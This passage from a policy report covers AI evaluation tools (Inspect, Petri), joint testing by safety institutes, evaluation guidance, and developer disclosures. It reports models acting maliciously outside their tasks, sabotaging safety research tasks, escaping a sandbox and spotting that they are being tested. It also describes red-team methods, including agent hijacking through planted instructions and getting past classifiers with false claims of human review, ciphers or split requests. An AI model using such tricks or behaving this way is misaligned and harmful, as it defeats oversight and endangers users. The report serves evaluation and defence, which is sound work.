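With the first pattern, the 8-point gap is fairly good evidence that B is better. With the second, pairing barely helps, because the models agree hardly more often than two unrelated models would. Anyone with both logs can tell which pattern occurred, but the totals of 62 and 70 are the same in either case.

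According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers*, most of Inspect's ready-made scorers report a standard error next to the accuracy by default. A paired comparison of two models takes an extra calculation, but the logs already contain the data for it. Outsiders can repeat the calculation only if the evaluator shares enough of the logs. This is difficult for the private tests that institutes rely on, because a full log contains the questions.

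Evaluators also often run each problem K times and average the results. Repeats reduce the noise between runs but not the variation due to which problems are in the test. Abbas and colleagues suggest running 100 problems ten times each to measure both, then choosing K so that the average variance between runs, divided by K, is much smaller than the variance between problems. Further repeats cost money and add little precision.

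The formula can also understate the uncertainty. If the 100 problems are 20 scenarios with five questions each, a model that misunderstands one scenario may fail all five questions, so the test gives less information than 100 independent problems would. Inspect's users can account for this with clustered standard errors, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* covers. Standard errors of any kind do not account for cheating or poor elicitation.

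Abbas and colleagues took these methods largely from a 2024 paper by Evan Miller of Anthropic, whom they also thank for guidance. In this case, government-funded software is spreading an AI developer's idea of good practice.

### The release and the shared library

JJ Allaire, who had founded RStudio, a company whose tools many statisticians use, created Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). The institute released it under an open-source licence on 10 May 2024. The UK government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), described it as the first testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use. Standardisation was an aim from the beginning, as the announcement said that Inspect would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the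 world".

Inspect is more useful when its users also have shared tests to run. In November 2024 AISI launched Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made evaluations, with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that later managed it. The library began with dozens of evaluations. Allaire pointed out in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that some were agent benchmarks that used to take a long time to set up and that users could now run with a single command. The library grew to more than 70 evaluations by July 2025 and to over 120 by May 2026, when they contained more than 200 separate tests in total.

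Volunteers wrote many of these, and the maintainers tried to hold them to common rules. One set of rules came from AISI's own standard for evaluations of autonomous systems, which requires automatic checks of any custom tool or scorer. Contributors also had to run frontier models on part of the test and get within 5% of the published result. To save money, they often used a random subset, at most $100 worth or 10–20% of the data, which makes the rule fairly rough. If the 5% means percentage points and a model's true score is 62%, a correct copy of the test run on 100 problems would fall outside the allowed range about a quarter of the time by chance alone.

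Since 8 May 2026 the library has accepted no new code. Contributors instead keep an evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. In Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the maintainers explain that full quality checks on every submission created too much friction, and they describe the present checks on outside submissions as "fairly minimal". The change should bring in more evaluations, but it leaves users to judge more of the quality themselves.

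Funding was also short. AISI had paid Arcadia Impact to run the library since January 2025. That autumn Arcadia asked for enough to employ the equivalent of three full-time people instead of 1.5, but budget limits and a new tax requirement reduced the figure to 1.2. Private funders supplied the $50,000 Arcadia requested to cover the gap. AISI and the US center were both using the library at the time. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it and, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, asks users who find a fault to upload a log that demonstrates it. The common log format therefore also helps with repairs.

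The software alone does not let a new team test frontier models. In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook covering the rest of what it had built, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The Playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate: the testing framework, which is Inspect.
- Isolate: sandboxes matched to the risk of the work.
- Connect: a point between researchers and model providers where an organisation can audit calls and control their cost.
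- Run: the machines, data and computing power that a researcher works with.
- Scale: the use of a supercomputer to host the largest open-weight models.

AISI suggests that other organisations could use it to build "their own AISI". A small institute can copy the first three layers fairly cheaply, but it would still need access to a supercomputer as well as the guide to using one.

AISI no longer develops Inspect alone, but shares the work with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded. Meridian also hosts Scout, the transcript tool that Transect is built on. If AISI's influence depends on its experts, some of that influence should have followed Allaire to Meridian. Anthropic chose Meridian in 2026 as the new home for Petri, one of its own testing tools, which is some evidence that this has happened. The evidence is limited because AISI still works on Inspect too.

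### Petri

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test models for tendencies such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had built it on Inspect. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore, such as one in which the model could hide a mistake from its employer. An "auditor" model then invents the details, plays everyone the target model deals with, and simulates tools and their results, so researchers don't have to spend days building environments by hand. The auditor can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcripts against a common rubric.

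Anthropic built Petri on AISI's Inspect, and says Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI then made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and later used it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs and AISI's Red Team now develop the tool together, and it has more than 170 built-in seeds.

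An institute that tests one company's model with a rival's tool invites suspicion. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, saying that independence from any lab would help people see the tool's results as neutral. IT Brief New Zealand connected the move to a wider debate about who should control such tools. The handover came before AISI tested Astra that September. It addresses the worry that Anthropic might adjust Petri in its own favour, but it does less about Anthropic's influence on the design, since the company's researchers first chose which behaviour to look for and how to grade it.

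The version released with the handover is also meant to make the tests harder for models to recognise. An add-on called Dish lets evaluators run the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it would have in real use. This should make the results more informative, though a model may still find other clues that it is being tested.

### Who uses Inspect

Among governments, the US center is the best documented user of Inspect. According to the August 2025 announcement, AISI helped it adopt the sandboxing tools. That autumn Michael Schmatz, an AISI researcher, wrote a statement supporting Arcadia Impact's appeal. He said the center had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking problems, on the one in Inspect Evals. Two of the center's staff also sent detailed feedback on the library. All this happened after the center was renamed in June 2025, so a change in political priorities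 did not stop it from using British software. AISI reports that other government institutions also use Inspect, but does not name them.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tests models for deceptive behaviour, switched from its own framework to Inspect before February 2025, after a three-month trial. METR, another independent evaluator, has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to Inspect itself. In June 2026 Mischa Spiegelmock of METR called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Both organisations examine frontier models for the companies that train them, so some developers have their models tested with Inspect even if they never install it themselves.

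The evidence is weaker for the developers themselves. Allaire reported in November 2024 that frontier labs were among more than 50 contributors to the code, but did not name them. There were over 240 by June 2026, but anyone can contribute, and someone who once fixed a small bug counts as much as a lab that runs all its tests on Inspect. Petri is better evidence, because it links Anthropic's regular assessments of new Claude models to AISI's framework. There are also smaller signs from companies and research groups that build for Inspect's users. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, offers a way to run Inspect evaluations on its processors, and Transluce's *Inspect* explains how to load Inspect logs directly into its tool for studying agents.

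Much of this testimony comes from AISI or from people who were raising money for the library, and they had reason to choose their happiest users. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* is more persuasive because it includes the drawbacks. Apollo expected to lose control over design decisions, wait longer for new features, and spend perhaps weeks moving its old tests, and it disagreed with some of the design. It switched anyway because it was tired of converting tests between frameworks whenever it worked with partners, and because AISI's engineers impressed it. They often answered complex questions within hours and added many requested features by the next morning.

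Apollo regarded Inspect as a natural "Schelling point", a choice that people converge on because each expects the others to make it. It did not mention government authority or access to unreleased models among its reasons. Influence that comes from this kind of convergence is hard to take away. When AISI lost access to new models for 17 days in September 2026, Inspect's users could carry on as before. The state still mattered because it paid for the engineers.

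### How far the software carries norms

A default setting spreads a practice easily, because people who have no opinion will follow it. Comparing Inspect with its rivals shows how much such settings can matter. Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and succeeds three times. Inspect by default averages the runs and gives 37.5%. Another open-source tool, lm-evaluation-harness, by default keeps only the first run, so the model gets either 0 or 100% on that problem. Over many problems the two methods should give similar averages, but the second is noisier. NVIDIA's evaluation software can use the same eight runs to estimate the chance of at least one success in four attempts, which is 93%. That figure is useful for studying attackers, who need to succeed only once. A reader who doesn't know which method produced a score could badly misjudge the model.

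Refusals raise a similar problem. Inspect normally scores a refusal as zero and counts it in the total, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*. If 10 of model A's 38 failures were refusals, its score would still be 62%, but it would have solved 69% of the problems it attempted. The 62% describes what a user gets, while the 69% is closer to what the model can do. Institutes care about both, and anyone who accepts the default has chosen the lower one, perhaps without noticing.

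Defaults can also spread bad habits. One of Inspect's standard scorers uses a language model to grade free-text answers, and unless the user names another model, the model being tested grades its own answers. AISI's example in the guide does name a separate grader, but a hurried user may not. The 30-message limit in the hacking example is harmless in a tutorial but could make a strong model look weak in a real test of dangerous capabilities.

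Inspect makes a test's weaknesses easier to find, provided that someone reads the logs, but it cannot make a poor test worth running. The scorer in the hacking example accepts any answer that contains the flag, including one that the model found on a website. An evaluator can also choose problems that every current model solves, get a tidy log with a small standard error, and learn almost nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Analysis* lists scans for faulty environments, refusals and signs that a model suspected it was being tested, but users have to decide to run them. Counts of users and contributors do not show how many run these scans, or how many publish the standard errors that Inspect calculates.

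Competing tools also support good statistical practice. NVIDIA's tool calculates 95% confidence intervals by resampling the scores 10,000 times and sorts failures by cause. Microsoft checks the automatic scorers in PyRIT, its tool for attacking models to find their weaknesses, against human labels. If Inspect disappeared, evaluators would mainly lose the common format that lets one organisation run another's test and read its logs, since they could still get error bars elsewhere. Inspect's developers have also made it easy to import tests from other frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute's catalogue, *Evals*, includes many from one competitor, Harbor.

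A common format also spreads mistakes. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library could create a monoculture that misses important capabilities, and that an error in one implementation could affect research across the field. In 2025, users told Arcadia that tests had failed without warning, for instance because a tool was badly configured or a model cheated unnoticed, and that they had to repeat the quality checks themselves. The US center's version of Cybench shows why repeating those checks may be worthwhile. If neither institute caught a fault in the shared code, both would get the same wrong score for a model, and their agreement would seem to confirm it.

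## Joint tests and published guidance

Two institutes can run the same Inspect test on the same model and get different scores. One may allow the model more tokens, reach it through a different cloud provider, or give the grader stricter instructions. Shared software records most of these choices, but each team still makes its own. Since late 2024 the institutes have been working towards a common method by testing models together and writing guidance.

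### Testing the same model together

The Network held its first joint exercise in November 2024, the month its members founded it. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led this pilot and chose to test Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts when answering questions about a supplied text. A pilot on biological weapons would have been closer to the institutes' main worries, but the members could not have shared the questions as freely.

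Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025. The exercise was meant to show whether test results change with the language of the test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

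The teams put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A language model and human reviewers both graded the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with language and type of harm, but the reliability of the automatic grader varied too.

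This second kind of variation can reverse a result. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts in both English and Telugu. If the grader catches 90% of the unsafe answers in English but only 70% in Telugu, the measured rates are 18% and 14%, so the model looks safer in Telugu. An institute with no Telugu speakers could easily miss the mistake, which is a good reason for countries to test together. The members concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture, that evaluators should test the grader's instructions more thoroughly, and that human reviewers need clearer rules.

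The third exercise, from July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. The teams took tasks from public benchmarks and used a mix of open and closed models. Because agent testing was so new, they focused more on problems of method than on which model did best.

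Teams' tests can differ in many more ways when they involve agents. Each team has to decide which tools the agent gets, how many steps it may take, and when to count a task as failed. Testing in several languages adds choices, such as whether to translate the files the agent reads as well as the user's request. If two teams translate different parts, they are no longer running the same test.

AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participating members, the same nine as in February. The United States helped lead the pilot but is on neither of the later lists. It still worked directly with AISI, and the two institutes wrote joint advice on analysing logs. The Network later based much of its guidance on an American draft.

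### The Network's first best practice document

The Network needed another year to turn this experience into guidance. According to AISI, its members met in San Diego in late 2025 to agree on practices and collect open questions. They had finished the document by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, particularly new ones, who run existing tests and use a program or a language model to grade the answers. It refers at almost every step to American guidance that was still a draft.

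The Network's guidance leaves out agents, safeguards, propensity tests, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, which make up most of what an institute does when it tests a frontier model before release. The members had run their joint exercise on agents a year earlier and plan to cover agents in later guidance. It seems they could agree soonest on the simplest tests.

The Network advises evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they look for a benchmark that measures it. They should review the questions by hand where possible, check that the best models have not already reached the maximum score, and consider whether a model may have trained on the answers. They should also ask whether automatic grading suits their purpose, because it favours abilities that a machine can score easily.

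The glossary also describes preregistration as best practice. This means that evaluators document and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they set up the model, so they cannot later quietly drop a benchmark that gives an awkward result. The US center defended its DeepSeek V4 comparison on the same grounds, saying it had committed to its benchmarks in advance.

**During the test.** The most specific advice concerns elicitation. The Network warns that evaluators often improve their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. If someone tries 20 prompts and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets:

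- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for a first look at how the model behaves
- a tuning set of 70–80%, for trying out prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

Splitting the benchmark makes the final score less precise, which the Network acknowledges only indirectly. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore, 150 to tune and 46 for the final score. If the model gets 62% of those 46 right, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 if all 200 had counted. A less precise score is usually better than a biased one, but 46 questions are too few to separate two models of similar ability. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark does not need such a large share for tuning.

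Evaluators must also decide what to hold constant when they compare models. The Network asks them always to score answers the same way, but lets them vary the prompts and settings when they want to find out what each model can do at its best. A fair comparison of abilities may therefore require treating models differently. The US center treated the models equally in its DeepSeek comparison, an approach that is easier to defend in public.

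The Network wants evaluators to record several settings in particular, because each can make two honest teams disagree.

| Setting | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Temperature (the randomness of the output) | Answers can differ between runs even at a temperature of zero |
| Reasoning effort | More effort generally raises the score, and the cost |
| Provider | One company may serve the same model with a shorter context or less precise parameters than another |
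| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Attempts per question | More tries give the model more chances to succeed |

After a test, evaluators should keep the code version and the full logs of both the tested model and the grading model. They should report the uncertainty of each score, read transcripts, and look for cheating and for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The Network also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean that the evaluator has set the model up badly. This check is sensible, but it gives the developer's score some influence over a supposedly independent one. An evaluator who investigates low scores more carefully than high ones will tend to get a result close to the developer's.

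The Network has not settled whether running a test with less computing to save money should count as good practice, or which of its recommendations a small team should follow first. No one can reliably measure whether a model identifies a situation as a possible test when its output does not mention it.

Several members addressed related questions in separate papers, which the AI Security Institute summarised. France's INESIA advised evaluators with few resources to begin with the decision the test should inform, and to try light tests before deeper ones. This should save money, but governments with different decisions to make will run different tests, which may work against the Network's other aim of making results comparable. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product, since users deal with a system built around a model rather than the model alone.

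Canada's institute argued in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should tell readers as much as possible about a test's purpose and method, except for details that could help an attacker or spoil the test, such as working jailbreaks and questions on biological weapons.

### The American drafts and NIST's test platform

The US center first published advice on managing risk and later moved to measuring it. Its first text, NIST AI 800-1, advises developers on the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models. The original draft of July 2024 set out seven objectives covering the whole life of a model, from anticipating misuse and guarding against theft to measuring the risk, deciding whether to release the model, and responding to misuse afterwards. The center published a second public draft in January 2025 and took comments on it until 15 March, according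 to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024).

NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, places fewer demands on developers. It is guidance for anyone who tests a model on how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. The center released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It was still an initial draft when the Network cited it in July. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the center said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which of the practices it listed were already established. The center promised further voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

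The Network's document closely follows the American draft on choosing and running tests but omits its final part, on analysing and reporting results, so an evaluator needs both. CAISI has also published a more technical companion, NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark scores. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the effects of the AI model and of individual questions together, whereas simple averages treat the questions as interchangeable. CAISI tested the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty of a score more precisely than current techniques.

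Some commenters on AI 800-2 published their letters. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the effort and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents.

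An average score can hide how reliable an agent is. Suppose two agents each score 70% over many runs. One solves the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, so it is dependable on those tasks. The other has a 70% chance of solving each task on each run. It will solve a given task five times in a row only 17% of the time, so a company could not safely rely on it for any task.

NIST took a different approach to comparability with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026. NIST runs the test itself instead of telling many evaluators how to run it in the same way. An outside organisation supplies a private dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST scores them all with the same metrics and publishes a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. The data never leave NIST, so nobody can train on them. The programme is voluntary and belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation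 Division, not to the US center.

AITE is at an early stage. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (version 1.0, 2026), it opened with three tests and results from a single model, and its four planned phases have no fixed dates. The first tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they have little to do with the cyber and biological risks that the institutes study.

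Defense One (2026) described the goal as a universal rubric, but NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results on these few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data. If the platform grows to the hundreds of tests NIST hopes for, it could settle many disputes about who ran a test properly. Everyone would then depend on NIST to run the tests correctly, and outsiders could not inspect the questions.

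### From finished models to development

All these texts except AI 800-1 deal mainly with models that already exist. On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which covers the period when a developer is still building a model. AISI argued that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. It described the practices and controls it thinks developers most urgently need, and it plans to work on them with developers and others. The paper is not a standard, even in draft, but AISI hopes the resulting best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

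The subject changed because of the incidents of 2026. When an agent attacks a real target during a test, the harm comes before any release, so an outsider's pre-deployment test cannot prevent it. AISI had its own incident of this kind and can speak from experience about the controls on a test environment. It has also been testing whether attacks can fool the monitors that some developers use internally, and it published early lessons in July.

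AISI can check a developer's account of a finished model by running its own tests. Checking how a company supervises a training run is harder, because AISI trains no frontier model itself and would need to see inside the company for weeks or months. Without that access, AISI might never find out if a developer endorsed every recommendation in its paper but followed only half of them.

OpenAI published its own early guidelines for training two weeks before AISI did. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations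 and the investigation of incidents.

AISI had already announced its work on safety cases, including cases for training, in August 2024 and published a template for part of one that November, so this timing does not mean that AISI was following a developer. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before either organisation took an interest in them. AISI probably helped to bring the idea into AI, but OpenAI could have borrowed it directly from those industries.

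### Guidance written with the industry

Such guidance may not change anything. If an institute writes it with developers and cannot enforce it, the easiest text to agree on is a description of what the developers already do.

Some evidence supports this. The US center says that AI 800-2 reflects its experience working with leading American AI organisations. It does not plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders cannot easily see what developers asked it to change. The companies' own texts also address similar topics. The Frontier Model Forum is a body that leading developers set up. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* discusses how to test for dangerous capabilities and describes the methods as emerging industry practice. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose nearly the same things as the Network does: the system they tested,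 its tools, and their elicitation methods, resources and checks on the results.

The overlap could mean that the institutes copied the developers, that the developers copied the institutes, or that both read the same research. It is more telling that the Network's advice requires very little of developers, since third-party evaluators have to split the data, keep the logs and read the transcripts. Developers benefit from better tests and lose nothing when someone else reports a standard error, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would accept guidance that slowed a training run.

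British MPs made a stronger version of the complaint in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published five weeks after AISI's paper. They praised AISI but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the government disagree about safety. The ten gaps they found in British policy included insufficient controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release, a gap that AISI's paper also addresses but that AISI has no power to close.

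Defenders of voluntary guidance can reply that a rule needs a method to refer to. If a law requires "adequate testing" and nobody has agreed what that is, a regulator cannot tell whether a company has complied. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and someone has to work out what this means for a particular benchmark. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal of November 2026, argues more generally that without common standards, regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them.

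The reply is right about the order of events, but it does not show that the methods must be voluntary or that developers must help write them. The same American proposal would have NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each within six months, much as the government already classifies nuclear facilities. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let a regulator draw on government analysis and independent research as well as industry practice. Its standards would be binding and could never be lowered once set.

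How much the institutes need developers' help depends on the subject. Statisticians and university researchers can judge whether a benchmark is sound, as the Princeton comment shows, so an institute can check developers' answers with them. But few people outside the companies know what happens during a frontier training run or what a proposed control would cost. The objection is therefore weak against the Network's document and much stronger against AISI's October paper, where developers supply most of the facts and would also bear most of the cost.

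ARI's rule against lowering standards would not fully solve this problem. It would stop a later government from weakening a good standard, but if the first standard merely described what companies were doing in 2026, the rule would protect that standard too.

Voluntary methods can also become binding in practice without a new law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service then certify the firms that meet them. A testing company that wanted government contracts would have to follow the method. Model developers would be affected only if government buyers also refused to buy models that had not passed such a test.

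## Which practices developers and lawmakers adopted

Free software and voluntary guidance have an effect only if someone acts on them. Inspect has many users, but using a tool is the weakest sign of uptake. Evidence of stronger uptake has to come from developers' system cards, repairs that followed an institute's findings, and the terms of laws and agreements.

### What the system cards report

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives an unusually full account of an institute's tests, with several hundred words on AISI's findings, which it attributes to AISI, and their limitations. Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI's later report gave a higher overall rate, 29.2%, so the card alone gives a milder impression of the model. AISI may have changed the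 scenarios or its definition of an attack between the two.

OpenAI also cited AISI's work to support its own worry that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. AISI had found evidence that the length of task the model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. But the seven-point safety overview at the front of the card describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor and leaves out the simulated supply-chain attacks.

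Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 drew a similar complaint. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at a Norwegian centre, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the researchers objected that Anthropic gave this finding little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. Still, Anthropic published an outside result that made its new model look worse than the old ones.

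Anthropic's other cards vary in how much detail they give about outside testing. The summary of the July card for Claude Opus 5 covers AISI's cyber range tests in half a sentence. The September card for Mythos 5.1 credits the discovery of a sandbox escape to "a partner", without naming it at that point. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

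Google has disclosed much less. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate, but did not answer when asked whether AISI or the US center had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in April 2025, did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without giving details, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. The blog thezvi made the same complaint about Google's next major model, Gemini 3. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate", so Google decides whether to involve outsiders unless a law requires it.

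Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety experts criticised both, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Meta has since become more forthcoming. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison on a personal website, groups Meta's document for Muse Spark (2026) with Anthropic's for Claude 4 because both explicitly discuss external evaluations, though these may not be an institute's. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers assessments of malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities, which xAI presents as its own work. AISI works on much the same risks, but so do the other companies, so the overlap is poor evidence of where xAI got its list.

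*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of the leading companies, found that reporting varies by developer, by auditor and from one audit to the next, and that model cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. According to some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined over time.

Testing by an institute and reporting that test are therefore separate practices, and developers have adopted the first more widely than the second. But Google's silence did bring a demand for an explanation, which distinguishes a norm from a habit. British lawmakers complained in a letter that Google had published a "minimal 'model card'" without substantive detail on external evaluations and had refused to confirm whether AISI took part, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google replied that it stood by its testing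 and was keeping its public commitments. The lawmakers relied on a pledge Google signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, so their expectation came at least partly from a promise to governments rather than from AISI's persuasion.

Institutes can publish their own reports on the models they test. The British and American institutes published an account of their joint test of o1, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, in December 2024, and AISI did the same for Astra. Readers can then compare the institute's account with the developer's, and the two gave different figures for Astra.

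### Repairs after an institute's finding

A fix to a developer's system is better evidence of an institute's influence than a paragraph in a system card, because a fix takes engineers' time. The most detailed accounts come from the developers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that AISI and the US center, then called CAISI, had found in their systems.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections, but then combined them with agent hijacking, an attack in which someone plants instructions that divert an agent from its task. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control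 the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The center had received early access to the product, but it attacked the released version. AISI's work with OpenAI began before release. From May 2025, AISI tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out in July and August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

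AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of OpenAI's classifiers. Beyond making these fixes, OpenAI tested its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded.

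Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking fragments. Anthropic patched the false-review trick and improved the filters against the others. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards because a patch would not have stopped other attacks of the same type.

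The public can check little of this. CAISI and UK AISI both confirmed that the work took place but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, so the only detailed account of each repair comes from the company that made it. Outsiders cannot rerun the attack on ChatGPT Agent now that OpenAI has fixed it, and nobody has published a list of findings that a company chose to leave alone. The two companies also stood to gain a reputation for openness, and the two institutes stood to gain proof of their usefulness. The accounts are still fairly credible, because the companies admitted specific and embarrassing failures that they could have kept quiet.

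The findings may overstate the danger to ordinary users, because AISI's testers had access to information and settings that no real attacker would have. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this access. That is a good reason to provide it, but it also means that criminals were not necessarily about to use the vulnerabilities the testers found.

There is little public information on the total number of flaws found. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, refers to "a large number" of vulnerabilities identified by AISI's testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the total at dozens, citing the 2025–26 annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds AISI. That is plausible, since OpenAI alone handled more than a dozen vulnerability reports in one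 summer. In the annual report, the head of the department gives a figure for testing activity, more than 30 advanced models tested (DSIT, 2026).

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont 2025), by AISI's director, gives a much larger number, 62,000. It comes from a study of attacks on agents, conducted with the security company Gray Swan, and is not a count of flaws found before a release. AISI has reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so any total depends heavily on how many systems it examined and for how long. A short list of flaws, with their severity and the date each was repaired, would be more useful than any of these numbers.

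The record from 2025 indicates that the institutes' findings led the companies to change the safeguards on models they released. Neither company described delaying or withholding a model because of those findings.

### The practices in rules and agreements

The strongest sign of uptake is a rule or contract that requires a practice. Three texts may qualify: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and the White House Accord of September 2026.

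The EU's Code resembles the institutes' practice in that it calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" means, and that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time.

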